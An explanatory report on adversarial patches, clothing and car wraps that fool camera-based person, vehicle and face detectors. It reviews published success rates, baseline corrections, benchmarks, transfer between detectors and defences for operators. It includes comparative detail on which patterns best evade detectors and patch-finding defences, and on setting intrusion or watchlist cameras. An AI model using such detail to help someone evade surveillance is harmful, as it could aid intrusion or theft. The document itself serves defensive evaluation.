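The bystander effect doesn't always leave people without help. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Research on emergencies probably overstates how often people would report unusual clothing, though, because a fight is an obvious emergency, while an odd shirt harms nobody and most people would feel foolish reporting it.

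Reports may also come too late. At a normal walking pace, someone crosses a 30-metre yard in about 21 seconds, less time than most phone calls to the police take. A phoned report may help a reviewer find the right recording, but it is unlikely to stop the crossing. A passer-by who can speak directly to a guard is much more useful.

### Natural looks and attack strength

An attacker who wants to fool both people and software is limited to natural-looking patterns, and the strongest of these can't be stronger than the strongest pattern of any kind.

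Duan and colleagues handle the conflict by having a program minimise a total of this form:

total = unnaturalness + λ × attack loss

The attack loss is lower when the attack works better. The program multiplies this loss by λ, adds the pattern's unnaturalness, and picks the pattern with the lowest total. Suppose pattern A has an unnaturalness of 10 and an attack loss of 0.8, while pattern B has 40 and 0.2. If λ is 20, the totals are 26 and 44, so the program picks A, which looks more natural. If λ is 100, the totals are 90 and 60, so it picks B, which is the stronger attack. In digital tests, raising λ increased the success rate by up to 20%, and enlarging the altered area increased it by up to 40%. Both changes also give the attack more influence over what people see.

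Lin and colleagues tested several patches on image files with nine detectors. A lower average precision means a stronger attack, and 100 is the score without a patch:

| Patch | Called natural in the survey | Average precision over nine detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 3% | 19.9 |
| NatPatch | 14% | 37.0 |
| Diffusion-made patch, computed on all nine detectors | 69% | 32.4 |
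| Diffusion-made picture, not computed to attack | Not reported | 66.2 |
| Random noise | Not reported | 72.8 |

The survey may have used different patches made by the same methods. The conspicuous patch was the strongest on average, even though its makers had computed it on only one of the nine detectors. When Lapid and colleagues compared the two older designs on five detectors, the conspicuous one was again stronger on four, though only barely on one of those four. In the filmed movement tests described earlier, the detector also found people wearing NatPatch in most frames.

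Sharif and colleagues measured the trade-off by adding requirements to the attack and asking people how real the glasses looked. Glasses designed to help one person avoid recognition passed as real 52% of the time, compared with 38% for glasses meant to work for many people. When the glasses also had to evade software that detects attacks, the share that passed as real fell from 49% to 43%.

A better method can improve both appearance and effectiveness. In digital tests against Faster R-CNN, AdvCaT succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 72% for Thys and colleagues' patch repeated across the clothes and 44% for NatPatch. AdvCaT also scored higher for naturalness. In physical tests, clothes with AdvCaT succeeded 86% of the time and clothes with random camouflage never did, so the computed pattern caused the detection failures. Much of the improvement came from simulating how cloth bends and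 shifts, since a version computed without this step succeeded only 19% of the time. Hu and colleagues still found a trade-off within the method, as giving the program more freedom to change the pattern made the attack stronger but made it look less like camouflage.

A natural look can also help a patch withstand software defences. Lin and colleagues tested a defence that finds patches and removes them from the picture. It raised YOLOv2's average precision from 2.7 to 24.5 against the patch of Thys and colleagues. With the same defence, average precision was only 11.6 against Lin and colleagues' own natural-looking patch, so that patch was the stronger of the two. The researchers suggest that the defence had learned to recognise only noisy-looking patches, in which case retraining it on natural-looking ones might help.

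*AdvTiles* (2026), a paper on patterned clothing, notes that researchers are still trying to make adversarial textures look more natural and less conspicuous.

### Does an attacker need to be inconspicuous?

An adversarial example does not have to be hidden. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) calls the belief that it does a common misunderstanding, and defines adversarial examples by the mistake they are designed to cause. How visible an attack can be therefore depends on the attacker's situation.

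Gilmer and colleagues argue that attackers rarely need a change that nobody can notice, though a less noticeable one may help them. They ask what a motivated attacker would do, and whether an easier method would achieve the same goal. At a guarded entrance, they expect an attacker to prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise, which can also fool the guard, to glasses that fool only the software. If the guard compares the visitor with the picture that the software has matched, the glasses would expose the wearer, because the picture would show someone else.

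Their traffic camera example is similar. A driver might alter a number plate so that software misreads it while people still see the original number. But people can review the photographs, and anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can challenge it. The misreading would achieve little beyond prompting a human review, so the driver would do better to make the plate unreadable to people too.

An obvious disguise is a disadvantage in the many places where people are present. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that an unnatural patch would prompt remarks such as "You're wearing a strange T-shirt", and proposes hiding attacks in logos and cartoon characters instead. The claim is plausible, but someone who remarks on a T-shirt won't necessarily report it. Strange T-shirts are common, and research on noticing suggests that most people would walk past another one.

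Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can give the attacker better deniability and may work longer before anyone discovers it. They also accept that a disguise has to make the wearer look like a real, ordinary person where guards are watching. They object to treating invisibility as a requirement and to assuming that a computed pattern is the best way to look ordinary.

That objection is more convincing for faces than for bodies, because a scarf or a hat can hide a face without attracting much attention. Hiding a whole body from a detector by ordinary means takes an object about as large as the body, which people would notice at once. A patterned shirt could therefore be a less noticeable way to hide a body, if it worked reliably.

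Whether that advantage is worth much depends on the site:

| Site | Does looking ordinary help? | Does evading the body detector help? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed yard at night | Hardly, because anyone there is suspicious | Yes, if it prevents the alert |
| Staffed entrance | Yes, but the guard may still check the visitor's face or pass | Hardly, because the guard can see the visitor |
| Street with a face watchlist | Yes | Only if the face software depends on the body detector |
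| Shop or station that follows people's movements | Yes | Yes, if it breaks the path |

In a closed yard, a guard will respond to anyone they see, so a natural-looking pattern has little advantage over an ugly one, and an attacker can choose whichever pattern works best against the detector. At a staffed entrance, the guard's judgement matters more than the detector's output. A pattern that both looks ordinary and evades detection is most useful in public places where software tracks people and staff have no reason to stop them. Operators of such systems can expect little help from passers-by, who may see the pattern clearly without knowing it has a purpose.

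## How attacks are tested and what success rates show

An operator who can't rely on passers-by to notice an attack has to judge the threat from published success rates. Many of these rates include cases where the detector would have missed the person even in ordinary clothes.

### What detectors miss without an attack

*A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* shows how much detection varies without an attack. The researchers filmed a person standing still for one minute in each of 72 combinations of distance (2.5, 5 and 10 metres), camera height (0.6, 1.8 and 2.4 metres) and eight angles to the camera. They repeated the series in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and in a laboratory. For each of five detectors, they then averaged the confidence scores of the boxes labelled "person".

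Faster R-CNN's average scores reportedly stayed between 0.99 and 1 in the morning and afternoon but fell as low as 0.55 at night and 0.57 in the laboratory. The scores dropped most when the person stood side-on to the camera.

YOLOv3 had trouble in different conditions. With the camera at 1.8 metres and the person 10 metres away, its average was above 0.5 at all eight angles at night, but at only one in the morning sun. The average was 0 at two of the morning angles, which presumably means the detector drew no "person" box. More light doesn't guarantee better detection, and conditions that are hard for one detector may be easier for another.

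These averages include scores only from frames with a "person" box, so a detector could have a high average and still miss the person in many frames. The tests also appear to have used only one person.

The researchers found similar variation in 17 street recordings from Tokyo, New York and San Francisco, each about four hours long. Average scores differed between parts of the same picture. In Tokyo, they were lower far from the camera and where a pole partly hid passersby. Anyone who tests a patterned shirt in such a spot without also filming an ordinary shirt there will mistake the effect of the location for an effect of the pattern.

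### Correcting for the baseline

A simple formula removes the misses that the pattern didn't cause:

corrected effect = (miss rate under attack − baseline miss rate) / (1 − baseline miss rate)

The corrected effect of an attack is the increase in the detector's miss rate divided by the share of people it finds without the attack. This gives the share of those people that the attack hides. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames without a patch and 65% with one, the corrected effect is (0.65 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 63%.

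Huang and colleagues give the necessary baselines for a simulation of their AdvSerial pattern in five kinds of weather. The simulated camera looked down at 60 degrees on people 8 to 12 metres away, from eight directions. The results for the pattern computed on YOLOv2 were:

| Weather | Missed without the pattern | Missed with the pattern | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.56% | 41.67% | 38% |
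| Hard rain | 6.94% | 43.06% | 39% |
| Fog and rain | 13.89% | 59.44% | 53% |
| Fog | 26.39% | 69.44% | 58% |
| Clear night | 30.56% | 79.17% | 70% |

The correction matters more for weaker patterns. A version computed on Faster R-CNN had a raw rate of 54% on the clear night but a corrected effect of 34%.

Even after the correction, the pattern worked better in conditions where the detector already performed poorly. Poor visibility, like distance, probably brought many people's scores closer to the threshold, so the pattern could push more of them below it without being any stronger in the dark. The formula removes the misses that bad weather causes alone, but it doesn't correct for bad weather making the attack easier.

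The corrected effect is better for comparing patterns, while operators can use the raw rate to see how often the system would miss someone wearing one. On the clear night, the detector misses about 31% of people even without the pattern, and the pattern hides 70% of the other 69%, which brings the raw rate to 79%.

Huang and colleagues generated 3,600 pictures per pattern, but 26 of the 30 rates they report for this test are multiples of 1/72, so each rate may be based on as few as 72 distinct cases. If so, the sunny-day baseline is 4 misses out of 72, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%. Correcting for a baseline anywhere in that range would give a sunny-day effect between 33% and 40%, so even an imprecise baseline is far better than none.

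### Threshold, overlap and choice of frames

The same video can produce very different success rates, depending on the rules for counting a miss. Suppose a detector gives these scores to a person in ten frames without a pattern and ten with one:

- Without: 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.82, 0.74, 0.64, 0.45
- With: 0.82, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47, 0.44, 0.38, 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12

| Threshold | Missed without | Missed with | Corrected effect |
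|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 70% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 90% | 88% |

Thys and colleagues used a detection threshold of 0.4 and Huang and colleagues used 0.5, so their success rates are not directly comparable. An attack would also succeed less often than reported if the camera's operator set a lower threshold than the one used in the test.

The overlap rule can distort a result even more. Huang and colleagues tested YOLOv2 with several minimum overlaps between the detector's box and the person's true position. As a control, they included a plain white patch:

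| Minimum overlap | White patch "succeeds" | Patch of Thys and colleagues | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 53% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 58% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 97% | 99% |

At an overlap threshold of 0.9, a blank white patch has a higher success rate than one adversarial patch and nearly matches the other. A detection box 100 pixels wide fails this threshold if it is shifted 6 pixels sideways, and nearly all these "successes" are people whom the detector found but outlined imprecisely. At a threshold of 0.5, most of AdvSerial's effect remains after subtracting the white patch's rate, and the corrected effect is 88% with the white patch as the baseline.

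The success rate also depends on which frames researchers count. In the movement tests described earlier, a video of the AdvSerial clothes would give a success rate of 91% if the wearer only stood, 64% if they only walked and 78% if they did equal amounts of each. A baseline test with ordinary clothes would not have revealed this difference, because the detector never missed people wearing them.

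In 2026, Yan and colleagues tested a patch meant to transfer between detectors. They treated the detector's own output on unaltered pictures as the correct answer, as Thys and colleagues had in 2019. Such a test leaves out people the detector misses even without a patch, although an operator would still want to know about them.

### How many people wore the pattern

Results from a test with thousands of frames may not generalize to other people if the same person appears in every frame. Build, height, posture and the fit of the shirt stay the same throughout, and any of these could determine whether the pattern works.

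A pattern that works on only 37% of people would still hide all three of three randomly chosen wearers about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three successes out of three can't rule out a pattern that fails on most people. Ten successes out of ten would be much stronger evidence, because a pattern would have to work on about 74% of people to have the same 5% chance of that result. Filming the same three wearers for longer doesn't improve the estimate of how many people the pattern works on.

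*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) examined the physical tests in seven papers on adversarial hats, clothing, patches and glasses, with particular attention to work that had received wide press coverage. One paper tested ten people, two tested five, one tested three and two tested a single person. The seventh, on the cardboard patch by Thys and colleagues, gave no number. Four of the seven reported nothing about the participants' age, gender or race.

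When Albert and colleagues asked for details, they learned that researchers had often tested the attacks on themselves, friends or colleagues. The clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height or weight, or how the clothes were worn, so readers couldn't tell whether these differences mattered. None of the papers discussed how participants had given consent or whether an ethics board had approved the tests.

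The critique concerns wearers' safety as well as the statistics. Several of the critics had heard from advocates who wanted to use adversarial attacks in dangerous situations. A protester who relies on a shirt to avoid identification could face arrest if it works only when worn by the researcher who designed it. Albert and colleagues recommend testing more varied groups, including those most affected by surveillance, and describing the methods fully enough for others to repeat them.

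Later studies vary. The face-paint test had 20 participants, but the DePatch clothing tests had only three.

### Benchmarks

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* points out that even careful physical tests are hard to repeat because fabric and print quality differ. Benchmarks avoid this by using software to apply every pattern to the same pictures. This gives researchers control and large samples, but the results depend on how realistic the software is.

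Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built *REAP*, a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. For each sign, they worked out how to tilt a patch to match the sign's position and adjust its brightness and contrast to match the light. They checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without printed patches.

They then compared this realistic test with a simpler one that pastes a clean drawing of a sign, with its patch, onto a background. The small patch was about 25 centimetres square. The large one consisted of two patches of 25 by 50 centimetres. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector:

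| Detector | Small patch, simple test | Small patch, realistic test | Large patch, simple test | Large patch, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73% | 39% | 100% | 82% |
| YOLOF | 89% | 39% | 100% | 86% |
| DINO | 57% | 28% | 96% | 84% |

The small patch's success rate was nearly twice as high, or more, in the simple test as in the other. The simple test was also a poor guide to which types of sign were easiest to attack, since these often differed between the two tests. Lighting was the most important difference between the tests. When Hingun and colleagues left out the brightness and contrast adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

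Their success rate counts only signs that the detector finds without the patch and then misses or mislabels with it. It is usually close to the corrected effect. For Faster R-CNN and the small patch, the miss rate rose from 20.2% to 50.5%, a corrected effect of 38%, and the reported success rate was 39%. The two measures differ more when a patch has little effect. On a version of Faster R-CNN trained to resist patches, the miss rate rose only from 17.4% to 18.7%, a corrected effect of under 2%, but the reported success rate was 5%. The reported rate is higher because it counts the signs that the patch hid but ignores those it made easier to detect.

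Road signs are flat and rigid, so these results don't show how well a shirt would work. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) included people in *PADetBench*, which used CARLA, a driving simulator, to test 23 physical attacks against 48 detectors. For each attack in the main comparison, they generated 7,200 pictures covering ten kinds of weather, two camera elevations, eight directions and five distances. They used the same scenes for every attack pattern, for random patterns and for no pattern.

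The success rate in these tests is 1 minus the ratio of the share of people detected with the pattern to the share detected without it. This equals the corrected effect. For attacks on person detectors, the success rate was mostly below 20%. The median across all 48 detectors was 7% for AdvTexture, 5% for NatPatch, 3% for AdvTshirt and 0% for AdvCaT. AdvCaT, a camouflage pattern, had succeeded 86% of the time in its inventors' physical tests. Some results were negative, meaning the detector found people more often when they wore the pattern.

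The original results may still be correct despite these medians. The attackers computed each pattern on one or a few detectors, often older ones, so a median over 48 detectors mostly measures how well the pattern transfers to others. The simulation also included fog, darkness and long distances. A pattern with a median of zero can still work well on the detector that a particular site uses.

Lian and colleagues show how much test conditions affect the results of ACTIVE, a pattern that covers a whole car. When they excluded bad weather, night and long distances, they closely reproduced its published result. YOLOv7's average precision fell from 93 without the pattern to 41 with it, compared with 85 for a random pattern. When they included all conditions, ACTIVE lowered average precision only from 91 to 76, barely more than a random pattern, which lowered it to 77.

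AdvSerial's weather test used the same benchmark software, but its corrected effects were higher, between 38% and 70% for the YOLOv2 pattern. The test covered only one camera elevation and a narrow range of distances, so these figures alone don't show that AdvSerial is that much stronger than the patterns Lian and colleagues tested.

### Detectors the attacker has not seen

An outsider usually doesn't know which detector a site runs. Huang and colleagues tested eight patterns computed on YOLOv2 against the smallest versions of three newer detectors. The shares of people found with five of these patterns were:

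| Pattern | YOLOv8 | YOLOv10 | YOLOv12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSerial | 64% | 67% | 92% |
| AdvReal | 83% | 86% | 93% |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 92% | 97% | 95% |
| AdvTexture | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| NatPatch | 98% | 97% | 98% |

YOLOv12 detected at least 92% of people, whichever of the eight patterns they wore. The results include no baselines, so some misses may have had other causes, and the raw miss rate is only an upper limit on a pattern's effect. AdvSerial therefore hid at most 8% of people from YOLOv12 and 36% from YOLOv8, although it had hidden people from YOLOv2 in 90% of pictures.

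A newer detector may still be vulnerable even if patterns made for an older one fail against it. An attacker could compute a pattern on YOLOv12 or choose a better stand-in than YOLOv2. In another test by Huang and colleagues, patterns computed on Deformable DETR defeated YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patterns computed on YOLO models defeated Deformable DETR 16% to 62% of the time.

Yan and colleagues report much stronger transfer. They designed their patch to lower the detector's confidence score, shift the box and disrupt the step that removes duplicate boxes. On pictures of pedestrians, average precision was below 45 for every combination of eight detectors, compared with 100 by definition without the patch. Their text and the headings of their results are inconsistent about which detector was the target in each pair. If the text is correct, patches computed on other detectors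 lowered YOLOv9's average precision to between 15 and 26, and a patch computed on YOLOv9 lowered it to 7.

These results come from patches pasted into image files. The physical trials didn't compare detectors and went no farther than 1.5 metres from the camera. Strong digital transfer therefore doesn't show that the printed patch would work on unfamiliar detectors at longer range, though it is a reason to test that.

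Two evaluations of Thys and colleagues' older patch gave very different results. Yan and colleagues report that it lowered YOLOv8's average precision to 16, but in Huang and colleagues' tests the small version of YOLOv8 still detected 92% of people. The two evaluations used different measures, and Huang and colleagues used the patch as originally published, whereas Yan and colleagues may have recomputed it for each detector. A claim that a patch "works on YOLOv8" could be based on either kind of test.

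Commercial systems add further unknowns, such as the vendor's training data, thresholds and updates. Huang and colleagues recorded their physical tests with a Hikvision surveillance camera but analysed the video with open-source detectors, so the results apply to the camera's images, not to Hikvision's own recognition software. The test of a commercial face recognition camera, in which volunteers held up a phone, came closer to a real attack by an outsider. Neither test measured how well patterned clothing hides a walking person from a vendor's own detector.

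### The wrapped car at Def Con

In August 2026, the security specialist Bill Swearingen ran the first public test of a project called noRecognition at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. He and Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computed pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a company known for its number-plate readers. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

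Swearingen developed the patterns at home over about a year. A model proposes a pattern, tests it on detection software and uses the result to improve the next one. He says he has run about 31 million tests and that the patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon body cameras and the face search company Clearview AI.

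A large number of tests doesn't show that the winning pattern is reliable, because a search that tries many patterns will pick out some that were merely lucky. Suppose a detector misses a car in 10% of frames and someone tries 1,000 patterns that have no effect, each on 20 frames. There is about a 91% chance that at least one pattern will coincide with 7 or more misses, an apparent success rate of at least 35%. To find out whether a pattern works, the tester has to choose it first and then try it on new pictures. Swearingen's patterns may well pass such a test, but the 31 million attempts don't show that they would.

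An attack that defeats an open-source algorithm may not defeat a product that contains it, because the vendor may have retrained the algorithm on its own pictures, changed the threshold or combined it with other software. A number-plate camera may also read the plate even if it fails to recognise the car. TechSpot explains that the wrapped car still appears in the recording, so a person reviewing the video can see it.

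Driving a wrapped car past a real camera is a more realistic test than pasting a pattern into a picture, so the demonstration deserves attention. But "effective" could mean that the system recorded no vehicle, identified the wrong type of vehicle or failed to read the plate, and each failure would matter differently to an operator. Measuring a success rate would require many passes with the wrap, at different speeds and in different light, and the same number by the same car without it.

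## Deploying camera recognition: defences, human review and law

A pattern that hides a car or a person from software matters only if somebody relies on that software. Before choosing a defence, an operator needs to know who would gain from a failure, what harm it would cause and whether anyone would notice.

### What a failure costs

| Use | Likely attacker | Cost of a failure | Would anyone notice? | Constraint that protects the operator most |
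|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access gate | Someone posing as an employee | An intruder gets in | Perhaps not until someone checks the entry log | Observers |
| Intrusion alarm | A burglar | A theft with no response | Only after the theft | Light, at night |
| Police watchlist | A wanted person, or someone who objects to face scans | A wanted person walks on | Probably not | Observers, if officers stand nearby |
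| Crowd count | Hardly anyone | A slightly wrong number | Probably not | Distance |

Distance and lighting do little to protect a gate, because the operator keeps both steady to help the face matcher work. Steady conditions also help an attacker, as the indoor tests of printed glasses showed. A guard who compares the visitor with the matched employee's picture is a much bigger obstacle.

In a closed yard at night, there are no bystanders to notice unusual clothing. A print designed for daylight may fade under the camera's near-infrared lamps, although researchers have also built attacks designed for those lamps. Distance is a less dependable defence because it weakens the detector as well as the pattern.

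Covering the face is the simplest way to defeat a watchlist camera. Officers standing beside a camera van can see a covered face and ask about it, but a camera on a lamp post may have no officer nearby.

A crowd counter rarely needs a special defence. Suppose 5,000 people cross a square and 2% of them wear patterns that hide them 40% of the time. The count falls by 40 people, or 0.8%, and people blocking one another from view may cause a larger error. Someone who wanted to make a demonstration look small would have to hand out thousands of patterned shirts.

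### Training on attacked images

A vendor can make a detector more resistant by showing it attacked images during training, labelled correctly. In the strictest version, known as adversarial training, the program computes a new attack against the current model at every step:

minimise E[max L(t(x, δ), y) over δ] over the model's weights

In the inner part, the attacker finds the pattern δ that causes the largest loss L. In the outer part, the vendor chooses weights that keep that loss low on average. If computing each attack takes ten steps and updating the weights takes one more, training takes roughly eleven times as long as usual.

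In the road-sign benchmark by Hingun and colleagues, a small patch had almost no effect on a version of Faster R-CNN trained to resist patches. The benefit of this training may be smaller for people in loose clothes, because signs are flat and look alike.

Training also works best against patterns similar to those in the training images. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on images with many kinds of patch, then tested them on two kinds that those images didn't include. SAC and NAPGuard look for patches in the picture, while Adyolo trains the person detector itself to recognise them. Average precision for people changed as follows:

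| New kind of patch | SAC, before and after | Adyolo, before and after | NAPGuard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCloak | 4 → 71 | 18 → 22 | 52 → 73 |
| AdvTshirt | 34 → 64 | 8 → 38 | 50 → 71 |

Retraining helped in every case, but Adyolo remained almost as weak against AdvCloak as before. An operator should therefore ask a vendor which patterns it held back from training and how the detector performed on them.

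Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, conclude that defences tend to resist particular kinds of attack and that none resists them all. One of their examples, defensive distillation, cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. It made the gradients that attackers use about 10³⁰ times smaller. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later computed the gradient at an earlier stage of the network, where it hadn't vanished, and defeated distilled networks every time.

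### Finding and masking patches

Other defences leave the detector alone and clean the picture first. LGS, short for local gradients smoothing, assumes that a patch contains sharper changes between neighbouring pixels than the rest of the scene. It measures the strength of these changes, g, on a scale from 0 to 1, and darkens pixels in blocks where the average is high:

new value = old value × (1 − λ × g)

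If λ is 2 and g is 0.4, a pixel value of 200 drops to 40. Pixels showing a smooth wall keep their values because their block stays below the limit. A striped shirt or a wire fence may exceed the limit even when there is no attack.

Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences, along with two that offer mathematical guarantees, in 2025. On image files, patches computed with full knowledge of each detector left average precision for people at 30.7, averaged over eleven detectors. These are the results with six of the defences:

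| Defence | How it finds a patch | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Rebuilds the picture with a model trained on ordinary images and looks for areas that come out badly | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Looks for areas that don't fit their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Uses a detector trained on patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Looks for sharp changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 |
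| SAC | Marks patch pixels with a trained model | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Zmask | Looks for unusually strong responses inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The top three defences are nearly tied on average, but NutNet's worst result is much better than the other two's. An attacker can choose the pattern that a defence handles worst, so the worst-case results in the last column matter more to an operator than the averages.

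NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet was better at preserving the detection of people, even though it located patches only moderately well. To preserve a detection, a defence may need to cover only the part of the patch that disrupts it, but it also has to leave the person visible. An operator therefore can't infer how many people a system will detect from a vendor's claim that it finds 95% of patches.

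In photographs of printed patches, LGS and NAPGuard removed the patch well enough for the detector to find the person again. PAD, which had done well on image files, did worse than many of the other defences because it sometimes mistook people for patches and covered them too. It also needed about 30 seconds per image, during which a camera recording 25 frames per second would deliver another 750 frames.

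Brighter light weakened the patches and improved the defences in these tests, although it strengthens some other patches.

### Patterns that a patch finder misses

Clothing is harder for these defences than a square patch. Huang and colleagues ran NAPGuard on 525 real images for each of eight patterns and counted how many it flagged:

| Pattern | Images flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 378 | 72% |
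| AdvReal | 352 | 67% |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 133 | 25% |
| AdvTexture | 47 | 9% |
| AdvTshirt | 24 | 5% |
| NatPatch | 5 | 1% |
| AdvSerial | 1 | 0.2% |
| TRDPatch | 0 | 0% |

NAPGuard almost completely missed the AdvSerial pattern, which defeated YOLOv5 in about three-quarters of real images. The researchers had designed AdvSerial to avoid features that such defences use to detect attacks. NAPGuard also missed NatPatch, but NatPatch is a much weaker attack.

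The result applies to the version of NAPGuard that was tested. Zheng and colleagues argue that defences miss natural-looking patches mainly because their training images contain too few of them, and retraining raised NAPGuard's scores against both kinds of unfamiliar patch. A vendor could add AdvSerial to the training images, but the attacker could then compute another pattern against the retrained defence.

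Zheng and colleagues tested that next move by computing patches with full knowledge of each defence. SAC failed easily, while PAD held up well because its large, complex model made useful gradients hard to obtain. PAD's result calls for caution, since defensive distillation once looked strong for a similar reason. Zmask and Jedi, another of the nine defences, have a sounder basis because they look for the features that make a patch effective, so an attacker who removes those features also weakens the patch. However, both were among the weaker defences on average.

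An adversarial patch detector can also trigger an alert instead of masking the patch, but this is practical on a busy street only if the detector very rarely flags ordinary clothes.

### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a particular person in a particular image. ObjectSeeker, one of the two that Zheng and colleagues tested, draws lines across the image, masks everything on one side of each line in turn, and runs the detector on what remains. If a patch covers only the person's chest, some of the masked images will exclude the patch but still show the head or legs. The software combines the detection boxes from all the images, so the patch can't erase boxes found in images that exclude it.

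This defence takes a lot of computation. With 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and two sides to cover for each, the detector has to process 120 extra images per frame. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of patches the guarantee covers.

The proof also depends on the limits it assumes. In a test with one T-SEA patch, average precision for YOLOv3 was 32 without a defence, 69 with ObjectSeeker and 87 with NutNet, which offers no guarantee. Patterned clothes that cover most of the body are a bigger problem, because a defence that masks the pattern also hides most of the person and leaves the detector little to find. Current guarantees are therefore more useful against a sign held in front of the chest than against a full outfit.

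### Thresholds that vary by location

Some parts of a picture are hard for a detector even when nobody attacks it. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* proposes adjusting each score to the place where it occurs. The software first records the detector's average score for people at every point in the picture. It then divides each new score by the average for the area inside the box:

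adjusted score = score / usual score at that place, up to a maximum of 1

A score of 0.4 becomes 0.8 where people usually get 0.5, but only 0.44 where they usually get 0.9. This has the same effect as a lower threshold in the difficult areas. The researchers tested it on street video, using one person and one apparently empty area from each frame they checked:

| Detector | People found, before and after | Empty areas with a false box, before and after |
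|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93% → 96% | 19% → 22% |
| RTMDet | 49% → 93% | 11% → 26% |
| SSD | 18% → 72% | 5% → 19% |

(The paper's text gives 24% instead of 22% for Faster R-CNN.) The two weaker detectors gained most but also produced many more false boxes. In a yard that is empty nearly all night, even a small rise in false boxes can add far more false alarms than correct detections.

Some of the boxes counted as false may have been correct, because the researchers used SSD to choose the people and the empty areas, and an "empty" area could have contained a pedestrian SSD had missed. They also compared the method only with the unaltered detectors, although a single lower threshold for the whole picture might have brought part of the same gain.

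The method targets weak spots in the scene and may not be enough against a strong pattern. In tests by Huang and colleagues, AdvSerial lowered the average score from 0.84 to 0.39. Dividing 0.39 by 0.84 gives 0.46, which is still below a threshold of 0.5. The method would help in frames where the pattern only just pushes the score below the threshold.

### Camera positions and evidence over time

Trackers and cameras with overlapping views can find a person whom one camera has missed, especially if the cameras face each other across a yard. Lowering a camera to see faces under caps also makes it easier to reach, cover or tamper with.

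The alert rule costs nothing to change and can matter as much as the camera. Suppose a detector finds a person in patterned clothes in only 8% of frames, as in the sneaking test of AdvSerial, and draws a false box in 1% of frames when nobody is there. Over two seconds, or 50 frames, three possible rules give these results if frames are independent:

| Rule | Chance of catching the wearer | Chance of a false alarm |
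|---|---|---|
| Any one detection | 98% | 39% |
| Three detections anywhere in the 50 frames | 77% | 1.4% |
| Three detections in a row | 2% | Under 0.01% |

The rule that requires an unbroken run of detections almost never catches the wearer. Counting detections over a short period catches most wearers and avoids most false alarms. Real frames are not independent, so a bush that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like one in the next. Operators should therefore test the rules on their own recordings before choosing one.

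### What a human reviewer can correct

Many operators have a person check each alert before anyone acts on it. This helps catch false matches, because the reviewer can compare the two faces.

Reviewers make mistakes too. In a 2014 study by David White and colleagues, passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. A reviewer who knows that the software has found a match may be more inclined to accept it, a tendency known as automation bias.

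A human reviewer sees only the alerts the software raises, so review cannot catch a person the software misses. Suppose 20,000 people pass a watchlist camera in a day and 10 of them are on the list. The software raises alerts for 7 of the 10 and for 20 people who are not on it, and the reviewer rejects 18 of the 20 false alerts. Two people still face a wrongful stop, and the reviewer never sees the three listed people the software missed.

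Suppose that an attack doubles the number of missed people from three to six. Alerts fall from 27 to 24, which is well within normal day-to-day variation, so the reviewer's records would show nothing unusual.

Published results of police trials have the same gap. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The number of arrests doesn't show how many wanted people the system missed. Overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but it's hard to know how much of that was due to the cameras without a comparison with similar areas.

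### Sampling video without alerts

To find people the detector missed, someone has to look at video it didn't flag. An operator could pick short clips at random, have a reviewer mark every person in them and compare the marks with the detector's boxes. If the reviewer marks 300 people and the detector found them all, the true miss rate is probably below 1%, because a detector that misses 1% of people would find all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

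Such a sample measures ordinary misses well but will seldom contain an attack. If one passer-by in 10,000 wears an adversarial pattern, there is only a 3% chance that any of the 300 does. Three additions would make sampling more useful:

- Reviewers can start with moments when another sensor disagreed with the detector. If a yard's motion sensor reacts 40 times a night without a "person" box, watching ten seconds of video for each takes less than seven minutes.
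- Staff can walk past the cameras in known patterns at unannounced times. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of fake weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert.
- After any theft or break-in, a reviewer can check whether the detector found the intruder and keep the recording as a test for future versions.

Sampling a watchlist camera is harder, because a reviewer can't compare every passing face with thousands of stored ones. The operator can instead add volunteers to a test list and count how often the software recognises them. This is also less intrusive than random sampling, in which staff look closely at people who have given no cause for suspicion.

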